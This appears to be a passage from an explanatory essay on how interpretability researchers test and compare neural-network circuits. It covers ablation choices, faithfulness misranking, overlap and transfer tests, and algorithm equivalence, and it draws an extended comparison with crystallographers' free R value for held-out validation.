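Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Nearly a fifth of all pairs match a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one, and their overlap can't exceed 0.1% even if the larger circuit contains the smaller. The early-layer statements also came mostly from widely spread circuits, and the late-layer ones mostly from sparse circuits. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, the flip rate fell, but 27.1% of pairs still placed the source of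 the behaviour in different parts of the network.

Agreeing on the metric or the ablation in advance would help only a little, since the flip rate was still 59.4% with the metric fixed and 70.1% with the ablation fixed. The ablation, in combination with the type of corrupted prompt, had a large effect on circuit size, but the metric had the largest effect on the final statement.

Mahale also checked whether the discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones. For each discovered circuit, Mahale drew the same number of edges at random from the whole network and applied the same rule. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. The discovery methods therefore do find something about the network, though not enough to make analysts agree. Before circuits were compared at equal size, the random ones seemed more consistent,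 with a flip rate of 67.7%. This was misleading because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches almost every component and always produces the same statement.

These figures cover one network and one task, and Mahale plans to repeat the analysis on a second network, Pythia-160m. The grid also lost 52% of its combinations, unevenly across metrics. Comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, lost almost none and supplied 52% of the surviving results instead of the planned 25%. Sufficiency, which measures how well a circuit works alone, lost 78%. The 73.2% therefore describes this mixture of analyses and isn't an estimate of how often two research teams would disagree. Mahale proposes requiring a minimum level of agreement across these analyses before companies use such statements in regulatory filings.

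### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Disagreement between analysts doesn't show which of them is wrong. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to identify errors by comparing circuits of equal size on a separate measure of quality, Q. They ran each circuit on 100 new prompts, replaced everything outside it by resampling, and defined Q as the share of prompts on which its answer matched the whole network's. For Greater-Than, they counted any valid later year as a match.

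They also calculated a faithfulness score F on a different set of 100 prompts, usually from the KL divergence, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. If B is the better circuit by Q and W the worse, the score misranks the pair when

Q(B) > Q(W)  but  F(W) > F(B)

To separate scoring from discovery, Geng and colleagues first made the candidates themselves. They took circuits from published studies and exchanged some of their components for others from outside the circuit, keeping the size fixed. They then compared the edited circuits with one another. The percentages show how many pairs each way of calculating F misranked:

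| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the Greater-Than task, choosing the circuit with the higher zero-ablation score was slightly worse than choosing at random. In the misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit's Q was on average about 26 percentage points lower than the other circuit's.

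Geng and colleagues then ran four automated discovery methods on the same tasks and compared the circuits each method returned. Under resampling, the score misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Most of these errors were small. The median loss in Q was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost 5 points or more. Each circuit ran three times on each of the 100 test prompts, so on most tasks 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Some of these reversals could easily disappear with a different sample of prompts. Zero ablation produced more serious errors, and 506 of the 2,192 misranked pairs lost at least 5 points.

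Changing the metric didn't prevent misranking. For the discovered circuits under resampling, the overall misranking rate was 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with logit difference and 17.6% with probability difference. Across all three ablations, the worse circuit scored higher on every metric in 1,354 comparisons, so agreement among metrics is weaker evidence that a circuit is better than it might seem.

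### How ablation distorts a circuit's surroundings

Geng and colleagues attribute part of the misranking to what they call context distortion. In the intact network, a circuit component receives signals from both inside and outside the circuit. The test replaces the outside signals, which changes the component's output and, in turn, the input to later components. The final score therefore depends partly on how well the circuit tolerates the replacements.

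For example, suppose a unit in the circuit outputs s + c − 4, or zero if the result is negative. The signal s comes from inside the circuit and is 2 when the unit should respond and 0 otherwise. The signal c comes from outside the circuit and is normally 3. In the intact network, the unit outputs 1 when s is 2 and 0 when s is 0. If a researcher sets c to zero, the unit never responds, and the circuit seems to fail. If the researcher instead replaces c with its average of 3, the unit still works. But if c varies between prompts, resampling it from another prompt could give a value of 1, which would also silence the unit. A rival circuit that doesn't use this unit would be unaffected, and could score higher even if it matched the network less well overall.

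An altered signal can also make a wrong explanation look right. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike those that occur naturally. The difference is harmless if later components ignore it, but it can also produce the predicted output by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Even interchange interventions, the harder test described earlier, have this problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that researchers don't know which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so any method for detecting the harmful cases is difficult to check.

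To test whether context distortion caused the misrankings, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs with a difference in Q of at least 0.5 percentage points. They left both circuits unchanged but restored some outside signals to their values in the intact network. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals, from large to small, and counted a success only if the same selection also corrected the ranking on held-out prompts. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that resampling had misranked. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the signal groups was enough, typically the inputs to a single component.

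This shows that the rankings depend on the surrounding signals, but it is weaker evidence that those signals caused the original errors. With up to 50 attempts per pair, some rankings might have reversed after almost any change, especially when the two scores were close. Geng and colleagues didn't run matched random controls. A useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how often it reversed the ranking. As the researchers acknowledge, restoration also can't serve as a better score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit couldn't compute by itself.

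### Whether the held-out criterion is neutral

Q has a similar problem because it also uses resampling. A circuit that still works with activations from other prompts has an advantage on Q, whether or not the intact network uses that circuit. When F also uses resampling, the two measures differ only in their prompts and in what they count. KL divergence measures changes across all the probabilities, while Q counts only changed answers, so a small shift between two nearly tied answers can affect Q more than a large shift that leaves the answer the same. Some misranking under resampling is therefore a disagreement between two reasonable measures of behaviour.

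When F uses zero ablation, comparing it with Q means comparing two ablations, and resampling wins by definition because Q is based on it. If Geng and colleagues had based Q on zero ablation instead, they would have counted many of the same disagreements as errors in the resampling score. The 53.4% for Greater-Than shows that the two procedures rank circuits very differently, but it can't by itself show which ranking is right.

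Some independent evidence supports Q. The published IOI circuit scores 99.0%, and the average falls to 47.7% for versions with three quarters of their edges swapped. But the published circuit for Python documentation scores only 34.0%, so a low Q may reflect a poor circuit or a poor test. Better evidence comes from networks that researchers built around a known mechanism, because the right circuit is known independently of Q. In one of these networks, 129 of 180 edited circuits scored higher than the known circuit under zero ablation, although they matched the network's answers far less often. None scored higher under mean ablation, and only two did under resampling.

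That result counts against zero ablation as a general way to choose between circuits. It doesn't show that resampling is neutral, because the known circuit may leave out constant signals, such as the position information in the compiled network, that zero ablation removes and resampling preserves. Q, like faithfulness, can't distinguish between mechanisms that give the same answers.

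## When two circuits count as the same mechanism

Two circuits with different edges may carry out the same computation, in which case there is no dispute to settle. Researchers often check for this by measuring how many parts the circuits share. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 0 if the circuits share nothing and 1 if they are identical.

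Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, showed that this index can be misleading. They trained networks to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then compared an ordinary network with one in which 75% of the weights were fixed at zero. In each network, they ranked the attention heads by how many circuit connections ran through them and kept the top ten. On proofs that both networks got right, the average index was 0.666, which is the score for two lists with eight heads in common. But many heads were tied, and the ranking broke ties in numerical order, which favours the same heads in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028.

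A high index can also be close to chance. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit from the same network more than once, the index for groups of connections was between 0.78 and 0.80, but in the sparse network, random selections of the same size scored between 0.75 and 0.77. They recommend that papers report the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline. Overlap compares only the parts that circuits contain, so finding out whether two circuits do the same thing takes a different kind of test.

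### Testing a circuit on other inputs

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether language models use different circuits for common and rare words. In their copying task, a prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. The rule is the same for all words. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training text of the Pythia models, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they searched for a circuit on three separate sets of prompts per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

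The circuits looked specialised. In all five networks, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4b, only 27% of a circuit's edges appeared in all five conditions, compared with 74% in Pythia-70m.

A cross-condition transfer test runs each circuit on prompts from the other conditions. If the circuits were specialised, they should do much worse there. In Pythia-1.4b, they averaged 88% accuracy on their own condition and 86% on the others. The gap was no more than about three points in any network.

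Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the edges that seemed specific to one condition. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the specific ones and measured the gain in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

A value near 1 means the edges help about as much on other conditions as on the one where the search found them, and a value near 0 means they help only on that one. The value was 0.97 in Pythia-1.4b, where the edges added 75.6 points on their own condition and 73.3 on the others. The lowest value was 0.81, in Pythia-70m, which was poor at the task to begin with.

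These percentages are probably weaker evidence than they seem. In every network, the gain equals the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit, yet the paper reports that edges unique to one condition close almost none of that gap. The added edges therefore probably included some shared by two, three or four conditions, which would help in those conditions too. The evidence from transferring whole circuits doesn't have this problem.

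The shared edges are further evidence for a single mechanism. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges common to all five conditions achieved only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy by themselves. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every edge that appeared in at least three conditions, they closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every network above 70 million parameters. The common edges also ran through the heads expected for copying, called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. All 25 heads with this attention pattern in Pythia-1.4b belonged to the common core.

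An interchange intervention gave a similar result. When the researchers copied a network's internal state from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, the four larger networks output the source prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as they did within a band. But the swap worked best in the last few layers, at the position where the network gives its answer. The result shows that the networks store the answer in the same form for common and rare words, but it is weaker evidence of how they find it.

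The added edges may still be slightly specialised. They helped their own condition by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to resampling because it disappeared under zero ablation. But in the three largest networks, the edges added less than half a point of accuracy under zero ablation, so there was almost no effect to compare. Under mean ablation, the difference in these networks was larger, between 4.8 and 6.9 points, but not statistically significant.

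### Scoring edges or whole components

Suppose an attention head sends its output to four later components, and a circuit includes only one of those four edges. Edge-level scoring preserves that edge and ablates the other three. Source-level scoring preserves all four, because the head belongs to the circuit. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use source-level scoring.

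Source-level scoring raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4b. Almost all the accuracy in the larger network came from connections that the proposed circuit left out.

Source-level scoring is especially unsuitable for comparing rival circuits. If two circuits contain the same heads and MLPs but connect them differently, the test preserves the same activations for both and must give them the same score, so only edge-level scoring can tell them apart.

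### Checking that the test can find a difference

Finding no difference between two circuits means little if the test could not have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt set which rule applied. Under one rule, the network had to copy a word from the prompt, as in the main task. Under the other, it had to look up a query word in a table it had memorised in training and ignore the rest of the prompt.

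Seven of the networks learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers tested whether the two rules used different parts of each network. If they did, ablating the attention heads after the first layer should damage copying but leave the memorised answers intact, and ablating the MLPs in the same layers should do the reverse. Six of the seven networks passed this test.

In these six, the circuits for each rule were 99.9% accurate on their own rule and averaged 57.7% on the other. Transfer efficiency was about −6%, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The Jaccard index was 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule and 0.21 across rules. The test can therefore detect two mechanisms when they use largely separate components. It is less clear whether it would detect two mechanisms that share most of their components in a pretrained language model.

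Sheng and Fu found a difference that mattered in their proof networks. Some proofs required combining two rules, and the circuits for these proofs contained components that were absent from the circuits for the separate rules. When they ablated those components in the sparse network, accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed above 99%. These components had a specific function, unlike the extra edges in the copying task.

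### Circuits that fail on different sentences

Mahale rejects the idea that the thousands of IOI circuits from the varied analyses are interchangeable versions of one mechanism. The evidence comes from comparing which sentences each circuit answers correctly. Pairs of circuits agreed 60.3% of the time, where agreement means that both were right or both were wrong. Some agreement is expected by chance, since two unrelated circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of sentences. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

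κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015.

The two studies reached different conclusions partly because they varied different things:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | The words in the prompts | The discovery method, ablation, metric, size threshold and prompts |
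| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80% of the network's own accuracy, above 70M parameters | From 51% to 95% on average, depending on circuit size |
| Main comparison | How well a circuit works on other conditions | Whether two circuits are right on the same sentences |

Many of Mahale's circuits were not good explanations of the behaviour. An accuracy of 51% is close to chance if the choice is between two names, and two circuits with accuracy that low will agree only by chance.

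Kappa is also a poor test of whether accurate circuits share a mechanism. Such circuits make few mistakes, and incidental details may determine which sentences they get wrong. In the copying study, kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different bands. If a low kappa meant different mechanisms, repeated searches on the same kind of word would find less similar mechanisms than searches on different kinds, which is hard to believe. Kappa is informative only when both circuits answer the same sentences, but the random seed in Mahale's grid also changed the sample of prompts.

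The two results are compatible because circuits found by one reliable procedure can differ in their edges and still be interchangeable, while circuits from very different procedures may not even behave alike. To compare circuits fairly, researchers would first require them all to reach the same accuracy, then run each one on the others' inputs.

### Comparing algorithms without describing them

Transfer tests compare what circuits do, but different algorithms can give the same answers. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose comparing the algorithms themselves. Under their definition, two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

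Nobody can examine every such network, so Sun and Toneva sample some. They take two networks and make variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. If the two networks use different algorithms, each should resemble its own variant more than it resembles the other network. If they use the same algorithm, either could be closer. With n rounds of two comparisons each, and s counting how often a network was at least as close to its own variant, the score is

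congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

When the algorithms match, each comparison is like a coin toss, so s is about n and the score is near 1. When a network is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva checked this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its contents. Each algorithm had 100 implementations, which had high congruity with one another. Different sorting algorithms had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how closely two algorithms were related.

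On IOI, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. But the families differ in their training text and architecture, which could make their activations differ even if the algorithm were the same. The method also depends on knowing the circuit, because altering a component that matters would produce a variant with a different algorithm.

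Sun and Toneva also proved limits on what similar activations can show. If d is the distance between the two explanations' sets of implementations and r is the measured difference between the networks' activations, then, under certain assumptions,

(r − e) / (L + 1) ≤ d ≤ r + e + w₁ + w₂ + 2ω

Here e accounts for how much the networks' outputs differ and for the error in relating activations to outputs linearly. L measures how sharply activations can change when the circuit changes, and ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of the circuit from the activations. The widths of the two sets, w₁ and w₂, are the greatest distances between any two implementations of the same explanation.

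The left side implies that two explanations differ if their activations differ enough. The right side is less helpful because similar activations imply that the explanations are close only if w₁ and w₂ are small. A vague explanation has many dissimilar implementations, so its set is wide. Nobody can list all the implementations in a language model to measure that width, so it is easier to show that two explanations differ than that they are the same.

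### Whether ties matter if an explanation works

In 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to a "pragmatic" approach that measures progress on proxy tasks. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic argument that researchers may not need to break ties between explanations and find a unique one if the ones they have can predict behaviour, control it or support decisions.

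This objection is a strong one. If two accounts lead to the same predictions and the same successful edits, nobody who uses them would act differently on learning which was true. The effort of choosing between them could go to problems where progress is measurable. A researcher who looked for the one correct set of edges for copying in Pythia, for example, would be choosing among edges that are largely interchangeable. A correct explanation also does not guarantee practical success. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and reliably controlling it.

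Méloux and colleagues give an example in which stating the goal of an explanation ended a dispute. Critics had warned that a method for locating variables might work only by activating dormant pathways. Defenders replied that the resulting explanation still let people predict and manipulate the output. Both points can be true, and which one matters depends on what the explanation is for.

Two explanations are tied only relative to the tests somebody has tried. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Tied explanations can likewise turn out to differ when someone tries new inputs, edits the network, or runs an audit.

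The copying circuits in Pythia-1.4b show how this happens with new inputs. On common words, circuits found with common words scored about 90%, and circuits found with rarer words scored 92%. On rarer words, the circuits found with common words scored only 71.7%, while those found with rarer words scored between 80% and 86%. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words contained more edges. So circuits can share a mechanism, score about the same on one set of inputs and still make different predictions on another. This matters more for safety measures. Joshi and colleagues point out that if changing an activation makes a language model refuse harmful requests in tests, this doesn't show that the model will refuse when someone tries a new way around its safeguards.

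Editing a network can distinguish between explanations that no ordinary input could tell apart. In the earlier example with two sufficient pathways, someone who believed that A alone produced the behaviour might delete A to stop it, but the behaviour would continue through B.

In an audit, the explanation is the product. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their "general logic", and Mahale argues that such a document is worth little unless a second competent analyst would file a compatible one. Mahale's loosest standard requires 80% of reasonable analyses to give the same statement. Even the simplest version, written for a person affected by a decision and allowing only two possible statements, reached only 72.9% agreement.

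A pragmatist could respond by adding the new inputs and edits to the tests. This works when the intended use is narrow and known in advance, and there is then no need to choose between explanations that pass equally well. It doesn't work for predicting what a system will do in untested situations, which is one of the main hopes for mechanistic explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that anyone who wants the network's true algorithm needs evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives. A pragmatist doesn't need that much, but does need evidence that the tied explanations agree wherever people will rely on them. Success on the examples used to choose an explanation doesn't show this.

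## How crystallographers use held-out data: the free R value

Protein crystallographers also once judged an atomic model, a proposed arrangement of a protein's atoms, by how closely it matched the X-ray measurements they had adjusted it to fit. Since the 1990s they have left some measurements out of the adjustment and used them to test the model.

### From spots to atoms

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. To find the shape, crystallographers grow a crystal containing a huge number of copies of the protein in a regular array, then fire X-rays at it. The electrons around each atom scatter the X-rays. The scattered waves cancel out in most directions but reinforce one another in some. A detector records these as thousands of separate spots, which crystallographers call reflections.

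Each reflection corresponds to a regular wave of electron density running through the crystal. Adding up all the waves gives a map of the density, and the peaks in the map show where the atoms are. In one dimension, and leaving out constants, the sum is

ρ(x) = Σ |F(h)| · cos(2πhx − φ(h))

Here ρ(x) is the density at position x, measured from 0 to 1 across the crystal's repeating unit. The sum runs over the reflections, numbered h. The amplitude |F(h)| is the height of each wave, and the phase φ(h) determines where its crests fall. The intensity of a spot gives the amplitude, but the experiment does not record the phase (Liebschner, Afonine and colleagues, 2019, *Macromolecular structure determination using X-rays, neutrons and electrons*).

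Suppose there are only two reflections, h = 1 and h = 2, both with an amplitude of 1. If both phases are zero, the density has one tall peak, at x = 0. Shifting the second wave by half a cycle gives two equal peaks instead, at about 0.21 and 0.79. The reflections are equally bright in both cases, so their brightness doesn't determine whether there is one atom or two.

Crystallographers recover the phases in two main ways. They can locate a few special atoms, such as ones with many electrons, and use them to work out the phases. Or they can take the known structure of a similar protein, position it in the crystal, and calculate phases from it. They then combine the phases with the measured amplitudes to make a first map.

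The crystallographer builds a chain of amino acids into this map. A program then refines the atomic model, shifting its atoms to bring the predicted amplitudes closer to the measured ones. The refined atomic model gives new phases and a new map, and the cycle repeats. This is partly circular, because misplaced atoms affect the phases and so can reappear in the next map, where they seem to be correctly placed.

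### Why a good fit is easy to get

The traditional measure of fit is the R value:

R = Σ | |Fobs| − k|Fcalc| | / Σ |Fobs|

Fobs is the measured amplitude of a reflection, Fcalc is the amplitude the atomic model predicts, and k puts the two on the same scale. If three measured amplitudes are 100, 60 and 40 and the predictions are 90, 66 and 44, the errors add up to 20 out of 200, and R is 0.10. A perfect fit gives an R of 0. *Crystallographic Structure Validation* (Afonine, 2010) puts the expected value for a random atomic model at about 0.59. Crystallographers used to take a value below 0.25 as a sign that an atomic model was essentially correct, according to *Model versus experimental data* (Kleywegt, 2006).

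R falls as an atomic model gains adjustable parameters, whether or not they describe anything real. Refinement typically minimises the sum of squared errors, Σ (|Fobs| − k|Fcalc|)², which is closely related to R. A new parameter can't raise the lowest achievable sum, because the refinement program can always leave it at the value that reproduces the old atomic model. In practice, the extra freedom nearly always lets the program fit some of the measurement errors as well, which lowers the sum. Similarly, a curve with as many coefficients as there are points on a graph can pass through all of them, while a straight line usually misses some.

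Protein models are especially vulnerable to overfitting because they have so many atoms. Each atom usually needs four parameters: three coordinates and a B factor, which describes how far the atom's position is smeared out. If the B factor allows different smearing in different directions, each atom needs nine. Joosten, Joosten and colleagues (2012), in *PDB_REDO*, found between 1.9 and 7.8 measured reflections per atom in crystals with a resolution of 3.0 ångströms (Å), about twice the length of a carbon-carbon bond. At the lower end, there are fewer than half as many measurements as parameters. Crystallographers add restraints based on known chemistry, such as normal bond lengths, but these don't remove all the freedom. In crystals of small molecules, measurements usually outnumber parameters by at least ten to one, according to *Estimation of Precision and Accuracy in Protein Structure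 Refinement from X-ray Data*. Leaving out weak reflections can also lower R, according to the same paper.

### Brünger's test set

In *Free R value* (1992), Axel Brünger applied a standard statistical method, cross-validation, to this problem. Before refinement, the crystallographer randomly selects some of the reflections as a test set, usually 5 to 10% of the total. The program refines the atomic model against the rest, the working set. The crystallographer then calculates R separately for each set. R-work measures the fit to the working set, and R-free, the free R value, measures the fit to the test set:

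R-free = Σ over test set | |Fobs| − k|Fcalc| | / Σ over test set |Fobs|

The method works because every atom contributes to every reflection. Withholding a tenth of the reflections therefore makes the whole map slightly less accurate rather than hiding a tenth of the protein. An atomic model that is close to the true structure should still predict the missing reflections. Brünger also found that R-free was highly correlated with the accuracy of the phases, which crystallographers usually can't check directly.

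During refinement, crystallographers use the two values to judge whether a change has helped. *Cross-validation*, from the manual for the widely used program Xplor-NIH, gives the example of adding water molecules to the atomic model. If R-free rises afterwards, the additions have made the phases worse, even if R-work has fallen.

Brünger suggested treating any atomic model with an R-free above 0.40 with caution. The gap between the two values also matters, but some gap is normal. *Errors in structural biology are not the exception* gives a formula for the ratio that refinement should achieve if the only errors are random:

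R-free / R-work = √[ (1 + aN/f) / (1 − aN/f) ]

N is the number of atoms, f is the number of reflections, and a is the effective number of independent parameters per atom, which is lower when the restraints are tight. With ten reflections per atom and a = 2, the expected ratio of R-free to R-work is √(1.2/0.8), or about 1.22, so a model with an R-work of 0.20 should have an R-free of about 0.245. Whether a result is good therefore depends on the data. Afonine considers an R-work of 0.18 and an R-free of 0.23 good at 2.5 Å resolution but very bad at 1.0 Å, where most published structures have much lower values.

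### A chain traced backwards

The two ends of a protein chain are chemically different, so the chain has a direction. But in a blurred map it can look like a featureless tube, which a crystallographer could follow from either end. Kleywegt and Jones (1995) deliberately traced a chain backwards in *Where freedom is given, liberties are taken*. This error puts nearly every amino acid in the wrong place, even if the path is right.

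The backwards chain fitted the working data well. Kleywegt cites it among several deliberately mistraced atomic models that refined to deceptively low conventional R values. Because of such cases, a value below 0.25 is no longer considered sufficient evidence that a model is correct, except perhaps at high resolution. But the chain fitted the held-out reflections poorly. Refinement had moved the misplaced atoms to where they best cancelled the errors in the working set. These shifts did not bring the atoms closer to their true positions, so they did not help predict other reflections.

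This is a harder case than a correct structure with a few unnecessary parameters. The backwards chain was a rival explanation of the same data, it was wrong almost everywhere, and its fit to the data used in refinement did not reveal this.

### How many reflections to hold out

R-free is an estimate from a sample, so it has a margin of error. Its standard deviation is approximately

R-free / √(2n)

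where n is the number of reflections in the test set. If R-free is 0.25, this is 0.25/√1,000, or about 0.008, for 500 reflections, and 0.25/√4,000, or about 0.004, for 2,000. Halving the error takes four times as many reflections. A change of 0.002 after adding a water molecule is therefore hard to interpret, and Afonine lists using R-free to decide about a single water molecule among its misuses.

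Pražnikar and Turk measured this effect in *Free kick instead of cross-validation in maximum-likelihood refinement of macromolecular crystal structures* (2014) by refining five proteins with 31 random test sets at each of four sizes. R-free varied most with test sets of 1% of the reflections and least with test sets of 10%. But a larger test set leaves fewer reflections for refinement, which makes the atomic model less accurate. The CCP4 wiki's *Test set* page quotes the crystallographer Randy Read's rule of thumb, which is to hold out 10% of a dataset with fewer than 10,000 reflections, but no more than 2,000 reflections from one with over 40,000.

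For small datasets, crystallographers can use k-fold cross-validation instead. They divide the reflections into k groups, often 20, and refine the atomic model k times, leaving out a different group each time so that every reflection serves as test data once. Manna, Tamer and colleagues (2021), in *A trimethoprim derivative impedes antibiotic resistance evolution*, did this for two forms of a bacterial enzyme because their 5% test sets contained only 763 and 512 reflections, and R-free was unstable. To avoid making the maps worse by withholding more data, they ran 20 refinements and averaged the results. For the normal enzyme, R-work was 23.6% and the averaged R-free was 26.2%.

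In *Validation of experimental charge-density refinement strategies*, Krause, Niepötter and colleagues (2017) used k-fold cross-validation to choose between two explanations of the same data. They were studying how electrons are distributed within small molecules, and the map of one compound had unexplained peaks near its fluorine atoms. The electrons around these atoms might have been distributed less symmetrically than the researchers had assumed, or the atoms might have vibrated unevenly.

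When Krause and colleagues relaxed their assumptions about the electrons, some of the peaks disappeared, but the error on held-out reflections rose. The dataset seemed large enough to prevent overfitting, with about 17 measurements per parameter in the most flexible version of the model. However, only some reflections carry much information about the outer electrons, and there were just 2.5 such reflections for each parameter describing those electrons. Allowing four fluorine atoms to vibrate unevenly did not increase the held-out error.

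Cross-validation therefore favoured the second explanation. For one of the four atoms, however, the uneven vibration was hard to separate from a parameter describing the atom's electrons, and the fitted values implied a negative probability of finding the atom in some places. Krause and colleagues removed the uneven vibration from the model for that atom and kept it for the other three. They concluded that a small drop in the held-out error is necessary but not sufficient for a physically reasonable result.

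### When test reflections aren't independent

Random selection doesn't guarantee an independent test set. Some reflections come in pairs, called Friedel pairs, that have almost the same intensity. If one member is in the working set and the other is in the test set, refinement has in effect already used the test measurement. Krause and colleagues therefore kept both members of each pair in the same set.

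Protein crystals can also produce less obvious pairs of related reflections. In a twinned crystal, two or more crystals have grown into one another and their reflections overlap. Afonine describes a twinned crystal with a resolution of 2.8 Å whose map was poor even though R-work was 23.4% and R-free was 29.4%, which looked good. When the researchers repeated the refinement with a new test set that took the symmetry into account, R-work was still 23.4%, but R-free rose to 33.6%. The original test set had therefore made R-free about four percentage points too low. Similar leakage can occur when a crystal's repeating unit contains several copies of a protein, and it helped to hide the errors in published structures of the transport protein MsbA.

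The same problem can arise when a crystallographer starts from an atomic model that somebody has already refined against a similar crystal. If the new test set includes reflections that the earlier refinement used, the atomic model already fits them. According to the crystallographer Tronrud, R-work and R-free should start out roughly equal for an unrefined atomic model, but if they are equal for a refined one, the test set isn't a true test set. The crystallographer can avoid this by using exactly the same test reflections as the original refinement.

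Joosten and colleagues had to automate such checks to re-refine tens of thousands of structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Their software rejects a test set with fewer than 500 reflections or more than a quarter of the data. It treats R-free as biased if it is lower than R-work, or if the gap between the two is less than a third of the gap originally reported. It then resets the B factors and refines for longer to remove the test reflections' influence on the atomic model. It is uncertain how completely this works, and the Xplor-NIH manual says only that a vigorous form of refinement removes "some of the memory" of the test reflections.

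Even without refining against the test set, crystallographers fit their result slightly to it every time they try several options and keep the one with the lowest R-free. Choosing among a few settings this way probably does little harm, but repeating it throughout a long project would make R-free increasingly optimistic.

### What a lower R-free leaves open

Krause and colleagues write that only sensible new parameters lower R-free, but Joosten and colleagues found that a more detailed description of the B factors typically lowers both R-work and R-free, so a lower R-free can't show that the extra detail is justified. Both groups treat a rise in R-free as a reason to reject the more complex version. When R-free falls, Joosten and colleagues also use the Hamilton test, which checks whether the improvement is larger than expected from the number of added parameters. The number of effective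 restraints is uncertain, so their program runs the test over the whole range of possible values. It chooses the simpler version if fewer than 30% of the tests favour the complex one, and normally chooses the complex version if more than 95% do. For results between those thresholds, it checks for other signs of overfitting.

R-free is also an average over the whole structure, so it can be good despite a serious local error. In another of Afonine's examples, R-work was 19.6% and R-free was 24.5%, which are very good values at 3.3 Å resolution. But a few bond angles were wrong by more than 80 degrees, because the program had distorted a small molecule attached to the protein. Those atoms were too small a part of the structure to affect R-free much.

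To find local errors, crystallographers compare the density map with the atomic model one amino acid at a time. The real-space R value is

Σ |ρobs − ρcalc| / Σ |ρobs + ρcalc|

where the sums run over the points of the map around that amino acid. Afonine uses a related measure, the correlation between the two densities, for which values above about 0.8 are good. In one stretch of 13 amino acids, most scored above 0.95, but one scored −0.08, which means that the map gave no support for its position. These local checks have a weakness of their own, because the observed map usually depends on phases from the atomic model.

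The free R value cannot distinguish between some rival models, whichever reflections are held out for testing. For example, an arrangement of atoms and its mirror image usually produce almost identical intensities, so crystallographers need other evidence to choose between them.

### The case against holding data out

Pražnikar and Turk argue that refinement no longer needs a held-out test set. Modern refinement programs use the test set both to expose overfitting and to estimate the errors in the current phases, and they weight each reflection according to that estimate. The working reflections can't provide a reliable estimate because the program has already fitted the atoms to them. But the test set usually contains only 5% of the data, which makes the estimate noisy. The test set also isn't fully independent, because chemical restraints link the positions of the atoms.

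Their alternative, the "free kick", changes the atomic model instead of setting data aside. The program estimates the typical error in the atoms' positions, then moves every atom randomly by up to that amount, which breaks the model's close fit to the working reflections. It estimates the phase errors by comparing predictions from the displaced atoms with the working data, then uses that estimate to refine the original model.

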